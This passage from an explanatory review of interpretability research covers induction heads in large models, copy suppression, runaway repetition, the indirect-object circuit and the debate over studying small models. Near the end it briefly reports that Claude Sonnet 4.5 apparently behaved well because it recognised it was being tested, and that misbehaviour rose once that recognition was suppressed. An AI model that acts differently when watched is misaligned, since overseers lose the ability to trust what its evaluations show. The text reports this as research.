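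This makes symbolic induction heads less like the two-layer circuit than their name suggests. They still attend to an earlier case and copy information from it, but they don't seem to need the previous item's role. Matching by position can handle patterns in which the next role depends on more than the previous one. It presumably requires the model to detect where each example begins, which the line breaks and carets make easy.

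The heads' scores support the same conclusion. In Llama-3.1 70B, the correlation between the symbolic induction score and the prefix-matching score was only 0.11. Yang and colleagues conclude that separate sets of heads perform the two functions, but a weak correlation across thousands of heads doesn't rule out a few that do both. The 2022 pattern-matching head did both literal and abstract matching, though it worked with categories rather than roles.

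### Whether they are function vector heads

The symbolic induction score correlated much more strongly, at 0.86, with the score that identifies function vector heads. Yang and colleagues call symbolic induction heads and function vector heads essentially the same, and Feucht and colleagues also equate the two.

The evidence supports this for Llama-3.1 70B on the rule task, but part of the agreement comes from the design of the tests. Both tests insert a head's output from one prompt into another at the final position and check whether the model's answer changes as the first prompt would suggest. When the task is to continue ABA, a head that encodes the task and a head that predicts the next role will produce much the same result.

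The claim that function vector heads and symbolic induction heads are the same in general is harder to defend. The results for verbal analogies suggest that different tasks use different heads, so a correlation on one task may not hold on others. The term "function vector head" also refers to what a head's output does, while "symbolic induction head" includes a claim about how the head produces that output. Tasks such as naming capitals also involve facts learned in training, which the rule task does not.

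Other heads contribute to function vectors too. When Yang and colleagues measured function vector scores at the third item of each line instead of at the end of the prompt, the scores correlated with those of symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but hardly with those of symbolic induction heads (0.06). They suggest that symbol abstraction heads work out the rule for each example and symbolic induction heads combine the results.

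### Training a small model on the task

If these mechanisms were easy to reproduce in a small model, researchers could analyze them as they did the two-layer circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on a simpler version of the task, with one example followed by an unfinished one. A typical input is the five tokens A1 B1 A1 A2 B2, and the correct answer is A2. The models had the same design as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

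The models reproduced only the first of the three stages. Three heads in the first layer acted as symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads formed. Instead, the model stored A2 and B2 in different directions of the residual stream at the last position. Over the following layers, it rotated these directions if the rule was ABA and left them in place if it was ABB, so that the output layer would read the correct token.

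Li and Webb suggest that the other heads may need more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Another possible reason is that the model received only one example, always in the same place, so it didn't have to search for earlier examples or combine several.

To measure how far a model relied on a general representation of the rule, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the averages to new prompts and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. The results depended heavily on the training data:

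| Training data | Share of answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |

The models with 100 tokens and two rules still solved new prompts, so they must have used another method at first. With much longer training, the share of switched answers rose sharply in the small-vocabulary models too. A model can therefore perform well on an abstract task before it represents the rule in a general way.

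Li and Webb also trained a network made only of MLP layers, with no attention. Its answers switched 100% of the time in all five runs. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. This seems right for the general representation of the rule, but the test is weak evidence about how a network computes or applies it. The MLP network received every token in a fixed slot, so it never had to search a long text for the relevant example, which is the main thing attention lets a network do.

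### Breaking attention scores into features

Scores for whole heads do not show which information a head matches on. *Sparse autoencoders* allow a finer analysis. Researchers train these networks to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called *features*, chosen from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the name of a month.

If feature a has direction d_a and strength f_a(i) at position i, the residual stream there is approximately the sum of f_a(i) d_a over all features. Ignoring normalisation and rotary embeddings, the attention score between positions i and j becomes

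Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_a^T W_QK d_b)

This resembles the expansion into 169 terms in the two-layer model, with features in place of the outputs of earlier heads. Using features means we don't have to multiply out the earlier layers, so MLPs are no longer an obstacle. With 50 active features at each position, the score has 2,500 terms in any layer.

In literal induction, the largest term should combine "the current token is 'urs'" with "the previous token was 'urs'". For the 2022 pattern-matching head, the largest term might combine a feature for month-animal lines at the new colon with the same feature at an earlier number. The expansion does not explain how earlier layers computed these features, and it misses anything the autoencoder fails to capture. Researchers must also analyse the OV circuit to learn what the head copies.

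*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) applied autoencoders to the outputs of attention layers rather than their inputs. It found that, among induction heads that had seemed redundant, some specialise in long matches and others in short ones.

Features may also reveal cases where a head is the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic study *attention superposition*, the possibility that a model spreads one function over several heads, each of which also takes part in other functions. If abstract matching works this way, no single head will score highly for it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a post on features and in-context learning. In both, the researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

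### What earlier layers must supply

To match the month-animal lines, a head needs information about the words' categories. Some of it could come directly from the token vectors. If "July" and "January" have similar vectors, the matching table W of the two-layer circuit could give them a high score even though they are different tokens. But a template depends on two words, so information about both has to reach the colon in the new line and the number in each earlier line.

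Heads that attend a fixed distance back could collect this information if every word were one token. But in the 2022 prompt, "strawberry" is sometimes two tokens, which moves the colour one place further from the colon. The model then needs earlier layers that find the colour by its content rather than its position, or that first combine the tokens of each word.

The model can't get a token's role from the token's vector alone. It has to compare "iac" with the other tokens in its line to determine that it is an A. A symbol abstraction head therefore has to produce new information before induction over roles can begin, whereas the previous-token head in the two-layer circuit only moves information that is already in the input. The induction step then produces a role instead of a token, so the model has to search again to find the answer. This requires three attention steps in sequence, one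 more than a two-layer model can perform.

Some abstract patterns may need fewer than three steps. Al-Saeedi and Härmä report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and continue it correctly. Li and Webb's models replaced the last two searches with a rotation in later layers, which might be harder for a model without MLPs.

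Having enough layers does not guarantee success either. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, did poorly on the rule task, but Li and Webb trained the same architecture from scratch to solve a simpler version of the task. GPT-2's failure may therefore be due more to its training data than to its architecture.

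## Heads that suppress repetition, and induction heads inside longer circuits

In the two-layer account, a head that finds a match copies the token it attends to, which directly raises that token's probability in the model's prediction. Larger models also contain heads that find a match and make the token less probable, and induction heads that mainly pass information to later heads.

### Heads that lower the probability of a repeated token

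In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described heads in large models that find repeated sequences as induction heads do, but lower the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence. They called them anti-copying prefix-search heads. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what one such head in GPT-2 Small does. They call it L10H7 because it is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero.

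One of their examples is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict "love", because it has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 forms its query from this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words more probable, including "war".

Suppose the model would otherwise give "love" a probability of 50%, "war" 30% and all other words combined 20%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, "love" falls to 18% and "war" rises to 49%. The loss on "war" drops from 1.20 to 0.71 nats.

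Copy suppression can also explain the anti-copying heads. In a repeated random sequence A B … A, an induction head attends to B because the key there contains the preceding token, A. L10H7 can attend to B because other heads have already predicted B. The two attention patterns look the same, but the heads have opposite effects on the prediction of B. If this explanation is right, removing the induction heads should weaken L10H7's attention to B.

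McDougall and colleagues compared heads from several models on repeated random tokens and on sentences containing two names. Among heads that suppressed the repeated token in both tests, the two effects were strongly correlated. L10H7 ranked first among GPT-2 Small's heads in both tests.

### How much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains

The weights fit the explanation well. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. When the researchers formed the query from the vector that predicts a given token, the head attended most to that same token in 95.7% of cases.

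They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. The restricted head could act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next, and it could only lower the logit of the token it attended to. The researchers measured how far this changed the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

share explained = 1 − D(restricted head) / D(ablated head)

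Averaged over ordinary web text, copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect. For example, if ablating that effect changed the predictions by 0.0100 on this measure, and restricting it to copy suppression changed them by 0.0023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The simple account of induction heads explained only 35% in the two-layer model tested by causal scrubbing, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

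The 76.9% figure does not measure how well copy suppression explains the head's attention weights, because the restricted head kept its original weights for the tokens it could act on. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the model's predictions and the earlier tokens, they recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and adjusting the scores for each token raised this to 61%. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on parts of the original test, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression.

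The head suppresses near copies as well as exact ones. For example, after attending to "prisons", it may lower the logit of "prison" more than any other token's. This resembles the fuzzy copying of induction heads, except that this head lowers logits instead of raising them.

### Copy suppression and overconfidence

Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out and makes the model less overconfident. This can lower the loss because extra confidence reduces the loss only slightly when the model is right but can increase it a lot when the model is wrong. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.99% lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats if that token is correct. If another token is correct, its probability is at most 0.01% instead of at most 1%, and the minimum loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2 nats.

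McDougall and colleagues also write that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident. This is presumably a mistake, because it contradicts their finding that the head reduces overconfidence.

Copy suppression could help with errors like the one in the *Harry Potter* passage, where induction gave too much probability to "D" after "Mrs". But it is unclear whether the head forms for this reason. It may form to counteract a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read and predict tokens. That can't be the full explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show a weaker form of copy suppression. L10H7 lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it improves.

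### Induction heads and runaway repetition

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over. Induction heads are a plausible cause, since every repetition gives them another match. Suppose each match has an attention score 4 higher than the other positions in a text of 100 tokens. A single match receives 36% of the attention, while five matches together receive 74% and ten receive 86%. If the same token followed every match, the head promotes that token more strongly with each repetition.

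Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that induction heads come to dominate the model's predictions. They compared the size of these heads' combined effect on the logits with that of the other heads:

τ = ‖l_ind‖ / (‖l_ind‖ + ‖l_other‖)

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this ratio rose sharply on a task that called for 512 repetitions but stayed fairly low on standard question-answering tests. As a remedy, the researchers divided the induction heads' outputs by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. After 512 tokens, the outputs are at 16% of their normal strength.

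This is weak evidence about unwanted repetition, because a prompt that asks for repetition requires a large contribution from induction heads. The researchers also write that the remedy let the model follow repetition counts accurately up to 512, but their table reports only 118.9 for a target of 512. When they tested the remedy, they varied how much they weakened the heads but not which heads they weakened. One author withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined", though a later survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), still presents the theory.

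Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared repetition that arises on its own with repetition already in the prompt. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and always chose the most probable next token. The models fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then made new prompts by writing each repeated phrase twice, which led the models to produce the same loops.

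In Pythia-1.4B, two heads strongly promoted the loop in both conditions. When the loop arose by itself, these heads reached their full effect only after the phrase had begun to repeat. Many other heads also made small contributions, and none clearly counteracted the loop. This suggests that other components start the loop and that copying heads help sustain it. Mahaut and Franzon selected heads by their estimated effect on the next token, not by their prefix-matching scores, so the two heads are not necessarily induction heads.

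When the prompt already contained the repetition, some heads favoured a token that would break the loop, and they did so more strongly with each cycle. Copy suppression would have this effect, but other mechanisms might too.

MLPs probably contribute to runaway repetition too. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers that contain induction heads with the layers that contain neurons active during repetition. The two sets of layers partly coincided in Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in the Pythia and LLaMA models. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) increased repetition by activating particular features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the largest effect in GPT-2 Small. Induction heads may therefore be one of several causes of runaway repetition, and how much of it they cause is unknown.

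### Induction heads that help to choose a name

An induction head can also help a model predict a word other than the one it attends to. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a logit that was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability.

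The researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. Previous-token heads copy the identity of the first "John" to the next position, "went".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to "went". Both signal that the name has appeared before and where.
3. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect this signal. Their output changes the queries of the *name-mover heads*, so that these attend less to "John".
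4. The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

In its usual role, an induction head would make "went" more probable after the second "John". That prediction would not help here, since the next word is "gave", but the location of the match is still useful. The S-inhibition heads receive the signal through their values. This is V-composition, which mattered little in the two-layer model.

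To find out what the signal contains, the researchers patched in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from sentences in which they had changed the names, the position the signal pointed to, or both. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a negative number means the model gave the wrong name the higher logit.

| Name information | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
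| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped names | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The repeated name's position matters more than the name itself. The researchers patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads together. Changing the position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%.

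The two main induction heads in this circuit meet the usual definition. On repeated random tokens, they are among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 that contribute most to the next token.

Wang and colleagues also tested how the induction heads get their input by patching only the connections into their keys at "went". Two earlier heads had a clear effect, and both mainly attend to the previous token. Patching the connections into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. These results are direct evidence for K-composition, which experiments on larger models have not provided. They also count against pointer arithmetic as the mechanism here, though GPT-2 may still use it in other heads or texts.

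When the researchers kept only the 26 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with their averages, the difference between the two names was about 3.10. Removing the two main induction heads and two others with less precise attention patterns reduced it to 0.97. Removing the three duplicate-token heads instead reduced it to 0.60. The circuit therefore depends on both induction heads and duplicate-token heads.

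The explanation also suggested a way to make the model fail. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names are repeated, and the signal that a name has already appeared no longer distinguishes John from Mary. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of such cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not have this effect, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

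Wang and colleagues' account is incomplete. They did not determine how the induction heads' output carries the position. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found large discrepancies that they could not explain.

### Compensation after ablation

Removing all three name-mover heads reduced the difference between the two logits by only 5%, though it should have stopped the model from choosing "Mary". Other heads, which Wang and colleagues call *backup name-mover heads*, began to promote "Mary" more strongly.

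Copy suppression also contributed to this recovery. L10H7 and another suppression head normally lower the logit of "Mary" because the name-mover heads predict it. For example, if the name-mover heads raise the logit by 3 and the suppression heads lower it by 1, the net gain is 2. If we then remove the name-mover heads, the suppression heads have nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two suppression heads account for 39% of the compensation in this task. The backup heads instead compensate by attending more to a name when the name-mover heads do not copy it.

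Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But copy suppression does not require dropout, since it also occurs in Pythia models trained without it.

Compensation makes it harder to measure the contribution of induction heads. Removing the heads that copy a token may also deactivate the heads that suppress it, which makes the copying heads appear less important. Selecting heads by prefix matching alone may pick out both kinds, as it did in the models that Şahin and colleagues trained, and the effects of removing them together could partly cancel.

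The copying score can separate these two kinds of head, but it can't reveal every role an induction head plays. The induction heads in the name circuit both match and copy on random tokens, yet they help the model choose "Mary" by signalling the position of "John". Finding that role required tracing which later heads used their output.

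## What other circuits found in small models show about the method

Large models contain heads that behave like the induction heads of the two-layer model, but one success is weak evidence for studying small models first. The case for that method depends on how often findings from small models also hold in large ones, and on whether researchers can predict which findings will.

### The argument from extrapolation

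The last of the six arguments Olsson and colleagues made in 2022 extrapolates from small models to large ones. Their measurements of training, including the phase change and the formation of induction heads, looked alike in small and large models with more than one layer. They ask at what size a different mechanism would take over, if large models used one, and why none of the measurements would show it. They grade this argument as an analogy and call its strength a matter of judgement.

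The alternative they find most compelling is that other combinations of heads may also form during the phase change, and above some model size these could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

The number of pairs of heads in different layers grows quickly with model size. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 such pairs. The 13-billion-parameter model, with 40 layers of 40 heads, has about 1.25 million.

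The 2022 measurements could easily miss such a change. Suppose the token-loss difference rises by 0.25 nats in both a small and a large model, and both form induction heads at the same time. Induction heads might supply 0.24 nats of the rise in the small model but only 0.10 in the large one, with other combinations of heads supplying the rest. The prefix-matching score would not reveal these other heads, since it detects only induction. Yin and Steinhardt later found that the relative importance of induction heads shifts with model size, which is the kind of change these measurements did not detect.

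One-layer models have no induction heads, so a researcher who extrapolated from them to larger models would have missed induction altogether. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this lack may also explain why, in earlier work, one-layer models did not follow the scaling laws that predict the loss of larger transformers.

### The selection problem

People cite induction heads to defend the study of small models because induction heads recurred in large ones. If researchers found 20 mechanisms in small models and four of them also appeared in large models, those four would lead to follow-up papers, while most of the other 16 would be forgotten, often without anyone publishing a failed search. A reader of the later literature would see four successes and almost no failures, although only one in five mechanisms recurred.

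Selection for circuits that recur in large models may have begun with the first paper. Elhage and colleagues had seen induction heads in large models before they presented these heads as their most interesting finding, so they did not predict the recurrence from the small model and then test it.

A fairer test of the method would check whether each conclusion researchers drew from the same small models also holds in large ones. Matching and copying carried over, and so did the dependence on previous-token heads, at least in the models where researchers have tested it. The position of induction heads in the last layer did not carry over. A full count would also include results that attracted little interest, such as the particular skip-trigrams a model learned.

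### Virtual attention heads

In the 2021 paper's two-layer model, virtual attention heads, in which one head moves what another has already moved, did little to reduce the loss. Elhage and colleagues speculated that they may matter much more in larger models, which is the paper's one explicit guess that a small-model result would not carry over.

One reason is that the number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head combinations with the cube. The other reason is that an ordinary head is a large unit, with a whole attention pattern and often 64 or 128 dimensions for the information it moves. That is wasteful for a small job such as tracking whether a text is in the past tense. A virtual head could do such a job by reusing two heads that already serve other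 purposes.

The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John" supports the guess, because its S-inhibition heads receive the output of induction heads through their values. But this is only one circuit, and it doesn't show how much virtual heads contribute to a model's overall loss. The 2021 method for measuring that contribution is also much harder to apply to models with MLPs.

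### The name circuit at different sizes

The same circuit is a better test of recurrence because researchers have looked for it in a series of models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. They first worked out how the 160-million-parameter model chooses the name, then used path patching to test whether the same connections mattered in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

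Each connection's score is the effect of ablating the expected heads divided by the effect of ablating every component that could have supplied the same input. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly select the name. The main steps of the algorithm therefore recur over a 17-fold range of model sizes. But the test starts from the small model's circuit, so it is better at confirming known steps than at finding new ones, and a score just above 50% leaves nearly half of the effect unaccounted for.

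The 160-million-parameter Pythia model did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Copy suppression heads work against the correct name in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of the wrong name, which has appeared more often. The heads follow the same rule in both models, so knowing the rule would not have been enough to predict whether they help or harm.

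Another result from simpler settings did not hold in a model trained for longer. In models trained on at most 50 million tokens, heads seemed to keep their roles once they had formed. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance remained stable. Pythia-160M is also a small model, so the earlier studies reached the wrong conclusion because their training was so short, not because their models were small.

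Tigges and colleagues also found that the important components appeared after similar numbers of training tokens at every size. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all Pythia models process the same data in batches of the same size, and batch size strongly affects when induction heads form. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and chose tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

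Results from the Qwen2.5 family are difficult to interpret. Venkatesh reports that removing one head eliminates at least 80% of the preference for the right name in these models, while Pythia models require removing two to five. In the two larger Qwen models, that head is in the first layer, so it can't use the output of any earlier head. Qwen may use a different circuit, or the ablation may damage something that all later layers need. Removing a first-layer head also ruined the same models' recall of facts, which fits the second explanation. The control for the name task doesn't rule that explanation out, because it removed a head from a middle layer.

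### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some abilities are absent from small models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy of three models on a standard test with four options per question, scored either on the letter of the answer or on its text.

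| Parameters | Scored on the letter | Scored on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has learned some of the answers but can't match them to their letters. It also failed a version of the task that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given random token. A researcher who studied only the two smaller models would have found no circuit to analyse.

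The methods developed on small models did work on the larger model. Calculating each component's direct effect on the logits showed that 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive effect on the correct letter. Patching these 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. An earlier head supplies information to their queries, an example of Q-composition.

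Explaining what these heads match on was harder. Their queries and keys seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "the third option", and the researchers could compress them to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour. Explanations can be incomplete in small models too, as the simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model was.

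Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the small models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in their training data, not because the task is inherently hard. If so, a small model trained on many such questions might learn to answer them. But it could learn a different method, as Li and Webb's small models did with abstract patterns.

### Addition on a clock

Besides induction, arithmetic is the clearest case in which a toy model suggested what to look for. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed that one-layer transformers perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, by treating each number as an angle and adding the angles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for this "Clock" algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

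They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair is the hand of a dial that completes a turn every T numbers. For 37 + 48, the hands on the ten-number dial point to 7 and 8. Adding their angles takes the hand past the top to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the hundred-number dial, the same operation gives 85. A network can add angles without calculating them, through identities such as

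cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later MLPs turn the result into logits.

To test the representation, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation at its first number with their fitted version of a different number. This raised the logit of the new sum's answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The fitted representation therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. On three of five other tasks, including division and multiplication, it did worse than a general-purpose compression of the same size, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

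The evidence is stronger for the representation than for the algorithm. A model could arrive at the dials for 85 without adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account in which language models do arithmetic with heuristics in particular neurons. They also cite work showing that some small transformers trained on modular addition use a different algorithm, called "Pizza". So even a complete explanation of one small network may not apply to another, much less to a language model.

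### Whether to start with small models

The best argument for small models is that researchers can check explanations of them much more thoroughly. In a two-layer attention-only model, they can multiply out the weights, train dozens of versions and ablate every head. This gives them precise hypotheses to test in a large model. Without the small models, researchers might not have thought to look for circular representations of numbers in GPT-J. They also used small models to practice activation patching and other methods that later worked on Chinchilla.

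In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team excludes toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small from the settings it recommends by default, because it is too easy to end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team accepts that there can be great projects on such models, but expects them to have a convincing link to an important goal and a *proxy task*, an objective test of progress towards that goal. The criticism carries some weight because Neel Nanda, who leads the team, co-wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers on induction heads and proposed the Clock algorithm.

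The team's alternative is to work on current models with the simplest method that succeeds. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives the example of Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, which did not require a circuit from a small model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems they hope others will build on.

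Defenders of small models can reply that this example changes a behaviour without explaining how the model produces it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals favours methods that score well over those that produce understanding. A commenter on the team's post argues that major discoveries, such as Newton's, often come from curiosity and have uses that nobody could have predicted.

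The DeepMind team thinks that some of the field should pursue undirected research, since it may lead to breakthroughs that focused work would miss, but believes there is too much of it because researchers find it appealing. Their own work on sparse autoencoders is a warning that a method can carry over to large models and still be less useful than its developers hoped. The technique scaled to frontier models, and the team spent much of 2024 on it, including on reducing its approximation error, but they learned little about its usefulness until they tried it on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built from its features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

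Findings from large models may not generalise either. The Chinchilla study covered one kind of question, on six topics where the model did particularly well, and its explanation failed when the answer letters changed. Today's largest models will also be replaced. The DeepMind team itself writes that most insights into a model far from future systems are not directly useful and mainly show which methods work. Defenders of small-model research make a similar claim, and testing methods on small models takes far less compute.

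The two sides disagree most about when to check a finding on a larger model. Small-model research is easiest to defend when researchers state in advance what they expect to find in larger models, look for it early and publish the failures. Doing so would also reduce the selection problem by showing how many findings did not recur.
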